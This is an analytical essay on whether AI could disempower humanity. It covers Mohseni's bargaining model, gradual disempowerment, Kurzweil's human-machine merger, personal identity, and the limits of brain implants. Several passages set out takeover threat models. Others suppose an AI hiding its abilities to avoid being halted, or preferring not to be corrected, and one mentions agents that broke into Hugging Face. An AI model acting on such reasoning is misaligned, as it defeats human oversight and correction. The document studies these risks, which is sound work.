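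Mohseni replies that comparative advantage means people add something to production, but they need to add more than they require. Better technology may reduce the share of resources people need while automation reduces what they contribute, so the outcome depends on which falls faster. Restrepo's conclusion that average wages will be higher holds "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but land and energy are scarce too. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) concludes that when production is abundant but such resources are not, access to them depends on purchasing power and asset ownership. A family that owns a farm would be better off than one that rents a flat.

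People's contribution may also last longer than Restrepo assumes. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people could keep a share of income for a long time if physical work stays very expensive to automate, because perception and movement take far more computing power than logic. But people who can replace each other gain little from being useful, so plumbers might be indispensable as a profession and still earn very little. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy the same help from several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

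### Growth, indifference and law

An AI economy could become so large that supporting everyone would take only a tiny part of it. Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the share of resources people need, but it doesn't give an AI that cares nothing for them a reason to give up even a small share. Growth does help if the AI cares somewhat. If capability rises from 10 to 100 and human productivity rises just as fast, from 5 to 50, people need only a fiftieth of the resources and the minimum alignment stays at 0.76. The argument then depends on whether people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow, and people can only reduce their need for food and land so far.

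An AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would keep their old standard of living if the AI could get everything it wants without touching what they have. His claim that people end up worse off therefore depends on the AI wanting the same resources they do. It could get those resources without a war by outbidding people for land and energy in an orderly market.

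Laws could protect people who have nothing to sell. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, suggests that people could live on income from what they own, under laws that all parties accept. Mohseni asks who would enforce such laws once people had no leverage. If other AIs enforced them, people would depend on those AIs being aligned. A built-in respect for the law in each AI would itself be a form of alignment. The same problem limits the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, because trade protects people only while an AI gains more from it than from cheating.

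If AI remains a tool, everyone else is bargaining with the people who control it. Mohseni considers a case where 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and data centres. Even with no alignment, this group stays above its old standard of living until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. That assumption seems realistic, and the result supports the prediction that power will become concentrated.

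### The assumption of insatiable goals

Mohseni proves what follows if people lose their leverage, but he assumes that they will lose it. He assumes that more capable AIs will also be more independent, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AIs can produce. People still build the chips and run the power stations. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, or if robots remain poor at physical jobs, an AI's independence might never get close to 1.

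The requirement for nearly perfect alignment depends even more on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. This means that as the AI's capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it relative to what that unit is worth to people. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 with insatiable goals, but none did when the goal's value didn't grow with capability. Removing that growth also lowered the typical requirement from 0.98 to 0.51 in cases where the AI was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people a lot of harm. These percentages reflect the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

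This is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI with a bounded goal, such as making a million paperclips, would not need all the farmland. A risky takeover is unattractive to such an AI for the same reason. Even then, Mohseni finds that some alignment is necessary if people also value the ability to correct the AI, since an AI with any goal may prefer not to be corrected.

The model's definition of alignment may also exaggerate how much alignment is necessary. In the model, the AI weighs people's welfare against its goal, so a more capable AI gives up more of its goal by being kind. An AI that refused to take what belongs to others wouldn't make this comparison, just as most people don't calculate the value of a stranger's wallet before deciding not to steal it. Such restraint still counts as alignment, and developers would have to make it robust, but it need not become harder to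 achieve in proportion to the AI's capability.

### A rival to the war scenario or a route into it

Gradual disempowerment is an alternative to the war scenario as an account of how people lose control. It doesn't require machines to have independent goals or be able to win a war, so evidence against either premise doesn't refute it. *Shell Games and Flinches* acknowledges that it matters most if no sudden takeover comes first.

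But people would probably not accept the loss quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one bloc, and those who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it to form another. The mere expectation of a technological Singularity might set off the upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but think machine police might suppress it.

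Jedlička is convincing that people would resist, but less convincing about what resistance would achieve, since the Luddites lost. The conflict he describes is also mainly between people. It would be closer to the machine-war scenario if AIs defended their position for reasons of their own. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robots with legal rights come to outnumber people as consumers and voters, and solar panels replace farms. Hungry people rise up, and the machines kill them as pests. The violence begins only after people have lost nearly everything, and it is too brief to be much of a war.

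Mohseni's model suggests that the more dangerous moment comes earlier, when the commitment problem may lead people who foresee a worse deal from the next generation of AI to halt its development. In his numerical example, people halt at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of the possible futures he examines if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 per cent if its alignment is 0.8. A moderately aligned AI can make a halt more likely because it treats people better now, which gives them more to lose. Halts that leave both sides worse off disappear only when alignment passes about 0.995.

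If the AI can resist a halt, trying to halt it leads to the preventive war that Goldstein fears. People may also wait too long to halt an AI. An AI that expects people to halt anything very capable has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is well aligned. Once hospitals, banks and power grids depend on AI, switching it off seriously harms the people who do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends keeping independent backup systems and people who still know how to do the work, so that an organisation with the legal right to stop a system can do so without causing such harm.

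The risk of war is therefore probably highest partway through the process, when people can see what they are losing and can still fight for it. Later, machines that run the police and the food supply could quickly end a revolt or prevent one.

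## Merging with machines so that there are no two sides

Kurzweil answers the machine-war scenario by predicting that humans and machines will merge, leaving only one side. Wars and treaties both need two, so if he is right, it hardly matters who would win a war or whether a treaty would hold.

He has given this answer for more than twenty years. It combines the claims that AI grows out of human civilisation, that markets and institutions shape it, that billions of people will have it, and that it will be inside their brains. Some of these could be true even if others are false.

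### Kurzweil's case from 2005 to 2026

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) suggests stopping tiny self-replicating machines from spreading by designing them so that they can't copy themselves without a code from outside. He admits that such barriers would fail against hostile AI, because an intelligent machine would easily get round them. He proposes instead to let AI develop in an open market, where buyers have to accept each small step. AI would then emerge from many separate efforts, become part of civilisation's infrastructure, and finally enter people's bodies and brains. He concludes that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He thinks secret government programmes would only drive development underground, where dangerous uses would be more likely to dominate.

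Kurzweil (2006) wrote that AI comes from within human civilisation, partly through reverse engineering of the brain, and is not "an alien invasion of intelligent machines coming from over the horizon". He predicted that people and machines would form a single civilisation. In 2014, after public warnings about AI from Hawking and Elon Musk, he argued in *Don’t fear artificial intelligence* that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people, unlike in films, where an AI fights humanity or one or two groups fight for control of "the AI". He thought the best way to keep AI safe was to improve human government and social institutions.

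Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, repeats most of this but hedges slightly, saying that AI will be us "in an important sense". In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that wants to link brains to computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he said at the announcement that the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, but that the company is still experimenting on mice. In November, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying of AI, "It did not come from Mars. We created that."

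Only the claim about brains would eliminate the two sides. A machine could learn good values from people, sell well and belong to billions of owners, and still be a separate party with its own interests. The other claims are reasons to think such a machine would be friendly, or that no single machine could dominate.

### What Kurzweil concedes

In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses and AI could protect them from nanotechnology, but he could name nothing to protect them from a hostile AI more intelligent than they are. If such a system is bent on destroying people, he wrote, "there is really not much you can do about it". He recommended openness and democracy as the best available answer but said it was not foolproof.

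Kurzweil is equally frank in the 2005 book. He wants society to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity, in the hope that future machines will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes, adding that people don't seem to agree on what their values should be. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, he says that AI will protect people from malevolent nanomachines. When a character called Ned Ludd replies, "Assuming it's on our side," Kurzweil agrees.

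So he offers the merger as a reason to expect that a hostile AI won't arise, rather than as a defence against one.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also concedes that the period in which biological and machine intelligence work together will eventually give way to a "postbiological era", and he only hopes that human values will remain influential in it. By 2024 he was predicting that people would start adding a machine component to their own decision-making in the 2030s. He expects that component to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, making human thinking largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. He asks where human decision-making will be then, but doesn't answer. He concludes that people shouldn't rely on an unstable distinction between humans and AI, and should work on making AI safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing.

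This is good advice, but it weakens his case. If AI had human values because it was part of us, nobody would need to align it. So Kurzweil is in effect saying that the merger will be safe if alignment succeeds.

His date of 2029 for human-level AI creates a further difficulty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a 2017 interview, he said that people's brains would not be connected to the cloud until 2035. Machines as capable as people would therefore exist for about six years before people could merge with them. In those years, people would have to rely on AI's human origin, on markets and on the number of people who have AI.

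### Shared origin and shared values

AI does inherit a great deal from people. In 2006 Kurzweil expected this to happen partly by copying how the brain works, but it has happened mainly through human writing, which passes on bad traits as well as good ones. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2017 that AI picks up racial and gender bias from the people it learns from, and described the industry's efforts to remove it. Those efforts are sensible, but they are needed because a human origin doesn't guarantee good values, so somebody has to choose which human traits a machine should keep.

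A human origin also doesn't determine what a machine learns later in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from human civilisation, but their makers hadn't wanted them to do that. A common origin doesn't prevent wars between people either, since the two sides in a civil war have usually grown up in the same country.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a different objection within weeks of the book's publication. His *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) answers the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us with the question "But which of us?" Hibbard expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the powerful allowed it. He pointed out that the same reasoning would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since "us" also includes the people who build and control them. He also thought Kurzweil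 was inconsistent. That October, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil evidently didn't trust openness to keep a virus safe, and Hibbard considered AI much more dangerous.

Altman raises the same problem in Fortune, asking whose values an AI should be aligned to if parts of humanity disagree. Kurzweil's answer in 2024 was to distribute AI's powers widely, so that their effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. But people disagree about values. If two countries claim the same island and each has an AI that faithfully reflects its values, the dispute will remain, with a very capable AI arguing for each side.

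Kurzweil's argument about markets is better, but it has limits. A company would soon lose its customers if its assistant emptied their bank accounts. Buyers are less likely to reject a product that harms somebody else, or one that harms them in a way they enjoy, as the flattering chatbots did. Armies also buy for different reasons than households do. Kurzweil himself expects military powers to race for superintelligent AI because it could be decisive in war, and he warns that they may neglect alignment as a result.

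Hibbard wanted regulation instead, with law-abiding AIs helping to find and eliminate the others. He also rejected Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get round safeguards designed by a lesser one, because a machine designed not to want to get round them would have no reason to try. This is right in principle, but it again depends on people knowing how to give a machine the goals they intend.

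### AI in billions of hands

In his argument about numbers, Kurzweil confuses using a system with controlling it. A billion people can use an assistant that one company trains and can change overnight. The merger he describes would make this worse, because he expects people's extra thinking capacity to be in the cloud, on computers that somebody else runs. A million people connected to the same model would not have separate control of it, and one bad update or one successful intruder could affect them all at once. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that software security would be the decisive issue at many levels of a human-machine civilisation. He also thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains.

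Many different systems under separate control would be safer, but Kurzweil conceded in 2014 that there would still be conflicts between groups of people, each enhanced by AI. He took comfort from Pinker's finding that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries. But a long-run average is a poor guide to the worst years, and Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that technology had made the Second World War deadlier. He was optimistic that humanity would survive, but less optimistic that it would avoid further "difficult episodes".

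A war between enhanced groups would at least have people on both sides who wanted to live, so deterrence and treaties might work. But it could start for the same reasons as a war with machines. Suppose two groups are equally capable today, and one doubles its capability every year while the other doubles every two years. After ten years the faster group is 32 times as capable. If the slower group sees this coming, it has a reason to attack early, just as people do when they expect the next generation of AI to overtake them.

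Some people would also refuse to merge. The Nation (2026) quotes Kurzweil telling anyone who chooses not to upgrade that "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Warwick similarly forecast that people without implants would become a subspecies. On this view, the merger would still leave two sides, enhanced people and everyone else. Hibbard feared that without regulation, the gaps in intelligence between people would grow larger than the present gap between people and their pets, while people kept all their competitive instincts. The most enhanced might then show the least enhanced about as much respect as people now show dogs.

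Kurzweil responds to the worry about inequality by saying that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that by the time it works well it is almost free. His example in 2017 was smartphones, of which he said three billion were in use. This is a good reason to expect that most people who want an implant will eventually get one, but a weaker reason to expect equality, because power depends on how much a person has compared with others. If the price of computing halves every year, a person who spends $100 a year on it and a person who spends $100,000 will both get twice as much next year, and the second will still have a thousand times as much as the first.

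### A machine part that grows a thousandfold

Suppose that in 2035 a lawyer connects her brain to computers that do as much thinking as it does. The computers' capacity doubles every year, and her brain stays as it is. After ten years their capacity has grown about a thousandfold, and her brain does about 0.1 per cent of the thinking.

Who is in charge depends on whether the lawyer's brain can still set the aims of the combined system and reject a plan, not on that number. The owner of a firm with 2,000 employees may do less than a thousandth of its work but can still close it down.

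At first she can, because the machine part proposes ten plans a day and she considers them all. Ten years later it proposes ten thousand a day, and she still has time for only ten. She has to rely on the machine part to choose which plans she sees and to explain them. The explanations may not help much. Kurzweil observes that if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, even the best player in the world wouldn't entirely follow without some kind of enhancement. The lawyer's enhancement is the machine part she is trying to check.

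A lawyer merged with an AI could insist on approving everything herself, but that would slow the system down. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that once an AI is better than people at most parts of a task, the human becomes the bottleneck, and systems without a human part may outcompete those with one. If rival lawyers let their machines decide, she will be under pressure to do the same. Companies face the same pressure to drop human review to keep up with competitors, but in her case the reviewer and the machine are parts of one person.

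Her position therefore depends on the machine part's goals. If it reliably shares her goals, it will serve her well and there will be no conflict. But an AI like that would have been safe outside her head too, so her safety doesn't come from the merger. If it has some other goal, niplav argues, it has the usual instrumental reason to get rid of its human part, because she could interfere with its plans.

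The machine may not need to get rid of the lawyer if it can send signals into her brain. People have long practice at resisting spoken lies, but the brain has no comparable defence against false signals sent straight to its neurons. An interface that only read from the brain would avoid this danger, but it would work like a very fast keyboard, and the lawyer would not really have merged with the machine.

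Musk has suggested that the machine part would simply feel like part of the person. In the writer Tim Urban's account, which niplav quotes, people say "I'm hungry" and don't blame their limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion and appetite. The lawyer would likewise say "I got it" when her AI solved a problem. niplav replies that the limbic system is a poor comparison, because it isn't a planner that has its own goals and is cleverer than the rest of the brain. The feeling of unity could also make matters worse, because if the machine's suggestions feel like her own ideas, she can't tell when it is manipulating her.

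A machine part with a bounded goal would have much less reason to remove or override her. It might also have a use for her vote, her bank account or her licence to practise law, which would give it a reason to keep her healthy and content. She would then be alive but no longer in control of her life, and her friends might not notice, because she would still appear to be a successful lawyer.

A more careful design might prevent this. niplav mentions that the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, could be identified and given to people with brain-computer interfaces, while the machine handles the short term. The people would then contribute something essential, but the design would be slow, so there would still be competitive pressure to abandon it.

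niplav complains that nobody seems to have written a clear account of what merging with AI would involve, and that most proposals amount to faster communication between a person and a computer. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil. He describes where the machine will be and what it will grow out of, but not how its goals will come to match those of the person it joins. Neither location nor origin is enough to ensure this. Cancer cells grow out of a person's own body and share nearly all of its genes, and they can still kill it.

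### Whether the merged person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the lawyer would survive the process, even if the machine part had the lawyer's values. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she imagines someone who adds a chip for memory, then another to connect to the internet, and then keeps going. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks.

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, quotes his comparison with a stream rushing past rocks, where the water changes every millisecond but the pattern can last for years. The body also replaces its molecules, so a person can't be a particular collection of them. Schneider calls this view patternism. It is a modern version of the psychological continuity theory, which holds that people survive as long as their memories, beliefs and character continue.

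Schneider's main objection is that a copy of a person's mind isn't that person. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* in Nautilus, she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the machine and still dying. The android has the same pattern and believes that it is Jake, but there are now two of them, so they can't be the same person. Having Jake's pattern is therefore not enough to be Jake. Schneider adds in *Future Minds* that destroying the original during the scan wouldn't help, because whether one person lives or dies can't determine who somebody else is.

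Schneider then applies this to a gradual change. At each visit, a doctor replaces 1 per cent of a patient's neurons with artificial ones that work the same way. The patient surely survives the first visit, but after the hundredth the brain consists entirely of new material, like the copy's. If the copy wasn't the original person, it seems that the patient must have ceased to exist at some point. Yet picking out one visit as fatal is absurd, since replacing so small a share of the neurons could hardly make such a difference. Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism. If so, people who rely on it might end their lives by merging, and the beings left with their memories would not notice.

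Defenders of psychological continuity reply that the patient survives because the change is gradual. Prinz (2013) summarises a version of this reply from Chalmers, who relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that survival depends on continuity. On this view, the person survives if each stage leads smoothly to the next. Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. Replacing one neuron with a chip is unlikely to disrupt it, and a person who went through the whole process would deny that it had faded.

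The same reply deals with a puzzle that Schneider borrows from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. As an officer, he still remembered being flogged as a boy, but he has since forgotten the flogging. If remembering an experience is what makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. The theory can avoid this by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, which links the general to the boy through the officer.

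Schneider's argument is a good reason not to trust a scan with one's life, but a weaker reason to think that a slow merger is fatal. In Nautilus, she considers adding a requirement that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The doctor's patient meets this requirement, but the android doesn't, because it appears suddenly in another place.

Kurzweil's argument requires the merged being to keep human values, and continuity still doesn't ensure that it will, because small changes can add up to a very large one. Suppose each upgrade replaced one in a hundred of the lawyer's values, chosen at random. Each step would leave her almost unchanged, but she would have about 37 per cent of her original values after a hundred upgrades and about 5 per cent after three hundred. On the continuity theory, she might well have survived despite losing most of her values.

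The thousandfold case may be only a step toward a more drastic change. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. But Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, think that implants should supplement healthy brain tissue and never replace it, because a person may simply be a living brain. They warn that even very large additions might be fatal. If the lawyer follows their advice, she falls behind, but whether she would survive replacing her brain to keep pace depends on which theory of personal identity is true.

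No experiment is likely to show whether someone who merges with a machine remains the same person. Turner and Schneider point out that a copy would have the original's memories and would probably believe it was the same person. Schneider thinks consciousness is easier to test, because a patient whose chip failed to support it should be able to report that something was missing. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about identity. They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute to customers, as drug companies disclose medical risks.

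*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* finds a conflict between the reasons for wanting to become more than human and the reasons for thinking it possible. People usually want the change because they want to be there to enjoy it. Following Parfit, the paper argues that this makes sense only if identity is something more than psychological and physical patterns. But people who think a person could survive the change usually believe identity is nothing more than those patterns.

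Kurzweil could answer, perhaps rightly, that preventing a war doesn't require anyone to survive in the strict sense, as long as the merged beings are peaceful and care about the same things. But if Schneider is right, a complete merger would prevent a war with machines because no people would be left.

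## Enhancing people so that they keep pace with machines

People might also stay safe by remaining about as capable as the machines. Kurzweil's merger, in which AI "will be us", would leave only one side. The argument from enhancement is that there would still be two sides, but the machines could not win. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the aim as a level playing field, since more capable machines would in principle be no problem if people could improve themselves to match.

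People might not need to match machines exactly. In the earlier example of a preventive war, they would have no reason to attack early if enhancement kept their chance of winning at 45 per cent or more.

### Vinge, Musk and Altman

In 1993 Vinge argued for enhancement, which he called intelligence amplification. He meant any improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on, and he thought it was already happening without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He expected amplification to reach superhuman intelligence more easily than AI would, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

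Most of the projects he proposed needed no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and decision software to take guidance from its users as well as give it. He thought a direct link to the brain could help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

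Vinge admitted that he had not found the clearly safer route to the Singularity he had hoped for. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might turn out gentler than an amplified human. He recommended amplification only because it might give people more options.

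Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink and has presented it as a way to help with AI alignment. He imagines AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind, alongside the cortex and the limbic system. He is also bothered that people can't speak or type fast enough to express what they think, which he calls the bandwidth problem. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports his promise, made on 30 October 2026, that within a few years output through Neuralink's implant would be vastly faster than the fastest human speech or typing.

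Altman gave a different reason in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He would rather have one team whose members all care about each other's wellbeing. Otherwise, people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

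Altman defined the merge loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun. His evidence was that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. But these are examples of machines steering people, which the merge is supposed to prevent.

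In January 2026 OpenAI joined a funding round of about $252 million for Merge Labs, a start-up that develops brain-computer interfaces, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that Altman co-founded the start-up, which wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence through safer interfaces with higher bandwidth. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster.

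For enhancement to keep people safe, four things have to be true:

- interfaces can raise human ability a great deal;
- they arrive before machines have pulled far ahead;
- they reach enough people to protect more than a small elite;
- the gain keeps growing as machines improve.

### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink's surgical robot inserts thin threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When a paralysed user tries to move a hand, software recognises the pattern of brain activity and moves a cursor instead. The company operated on its first patient in January 2024. By late November 2026 it had worked with more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves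 Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

Musk had forecast about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. If the number of users doubled every year from 30, it would reach a million in about fifteen years. All the present users also have a medical reason to accept brain surgery, whereas a healthy person would be taking the same risk to replace a mouse and keyboard that work well.

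The implants have become quite good. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced that one participant with an implant had reached 11.32, up from the previous record of 10.39. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) explains that this number measures how quickly and accurately a user selects targets, and warns that results from different laboratories are hard to compare because they use different tasks. Neuralink also used 50,000 hours of recordings to make its software more stable, and some participants who used to recalibrate for ten minutes a day now do so for about ten minutes a week.

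Brain implants produce language more slowly than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words a minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that a participant in a trial by BrainGate, an academic consortium, typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink's users have typed up to 40 words a minute, and its speech trial has reached 75. These are wonderful results for people who have lost their speech. According to Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, one man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used a BrainGate implant at home for nearly two years, and it decoded over 99 per cent of his words correctly.

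The closest thing so far to Musk's tertiary layer came in the autumn of 2026, when a man in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to give orders to an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's companies, and phoned his wife with a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) notes that Neuralink had tried these functions with only one participant and had published no detailed data on their speed or accuracy. The agent worked on a computer, just as it would for someone who typed the same orders.

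Implants that send signals into the brain are less advanced than those that read signals from it. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would turn a camera's images into electrical pulses and send them to the visual cortex. Clubic reports that no person has received it and that the company has published results only from monkeys, although Musk had promised a first human operation by the end of 2025. For decades, doctors have used simpler devices to stimulate the brain, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. But a device that eases a tremor or moves a cursor doesn't give its user a better memory or a new skill.

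### Ten bits per second

More electrodes may not help much, because the slow part may be the brain itself. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act, perceive and remember at only about 10. A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. The lower figure measures how much uncertainty about the result of a task a person removes each second. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses the key does not (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

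A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The Transmitter describes an American teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible positions, and specifying one takes 65 bits, so he averaged about 5 bits per second.

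The figure for the senses comes mainly from the eye. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats the calculation, multiplying the 6 million colour receptors in one eye by about 270 bits per second each to get 1.6 billion bits per second.

If the estimate is right, Musk is trying to speed up a part of the system that isn't the bottleneck. Scientific American suggests that he would probably be disappointed if he succeeded. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually be as fast as talking on the phone. The record for cursor control, 11.32 bits per second, is already about equal to their estimate of human speed.

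Engineers can build a faster device. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) measured more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests of an implant made by the company Paradromics. They gave figures of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and about 1 for electrodes inside blood vessels. But a person might have far less information to send than a device can carry. Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has good reason to want a high number, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that human perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second. At that limit, a person with even the fastest possible implant would communicate only four or five times as fast as Neuralink's record.

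The estimate is controversial, and it leaves out brain activity that doesn't affect the task. For instance, an implant might pick up a user's doubt about an answer even if the user gives that answer anyway. A low rate also matters less for giving orders than it seems to, because a user can approve a plan with one bit and the plan can keep an agent busy all day.

Speed matters much more for checking what the agent did. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word report. An implant that delivered the text in a second would save her no time unless she could understand it faster.

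Bostrom raised the same difficulty in *Superintelligence*. He noted that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large visual cortex interprets them. (This is less than the billion above because the retina compresses what its receptors pick up.) More data would do little for a person's thinking unless the rest of the brain improved too. He also doubted that people could send thoughts directly to each other, because every brain represents ideas in its own way. Since a screen provides most of an implant's benefits without the risk of infection or bleeding, he didn't expect implants to lead to superintelligence.

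These are strong reasons to doubt that implants will greatly raise human ability in the near future. niplav points out that Bostrom was discussing how to create a superintelligence, not how to make one safe, so more modest uses remain open. An implant could still be valuable if it let a person hold about eleven items in mind instead of about seven, or gave them instant access to an encyclopaedia during a conversation.

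### Why a one-off gain runs out

Suppose an implant overcame all these obstacles and made everyone ten times as capable overnight. niplav objects that this would raise human ability only by a fixed factor, while machines keep improving. If implants make people twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit is gone once the AI is twice as capable.

How long a gain lasts depends on how fast machines improve. METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026. If machine ability in general grew that fast, a tenfold gain would last a year:

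| Gain in human ability | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

On the same assumption, machines would take less than two weeks to match the roughly 9 per cent improvement in Neuralink's cursor record. The comparison is crude, since the time horizon measures the length of tasks, not ability itself, and the trend may slow. But steady doubling eventually overtakes any single gain, though a larger gain delays this.

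People would therefore have to keep improving as fast as the machines. A brain can't double its capacity every few months, but the computers connected to it might, and Musk and Kurzweil are counting on this. People would then be like the lawyer whose brain ends up doing a thousandth of her thinking. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objects that such a combination would hardly differ from an AI with no human in it. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who report his objection, add that Kurzweil has made the same argument. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but has said that it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of additional decades.

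Like the merger, the plan therefore works only if the AI is loyal. In a conflict with machines, the AI in an army's enhancements might side with the enemy.

Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that engineers could in principle get round this by building an artificial extension that works on the same principles as the brain and slowly grows together with it. A person enhanced in this way might keep roughly human values. But this would be a different project from connecting a brain to Grok, and would probably take much longer, because neuroscientists would first have to understand how the brain works.

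### The human part as a bottleneck

A person can also slow down the machines they work with. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI's work and one for a human to make decisions. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them spent on the human's decisions. An implant that made the human twice as fast would cut the total to about 35 minutes. A rival that let its AI make the decisions too, a hundred times faster than an unenhanced human, would finish in six minutes.

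niplav adds that speed is only part of the problem. As AI systems develop concepts that people don't share, somebody has to translate them before a human can decide anything, and the translation takes time and loses detail.

Chess is a useful test because organisers held the kind of contest that Vinge had proposed. In the mid-2000s, teams of people and computers beat both grandmasters and programs playing alone. Their advantage lasted for years, which is some comfort, but it ended without anyone deciding to end it. The programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds very little and may make the team worse.

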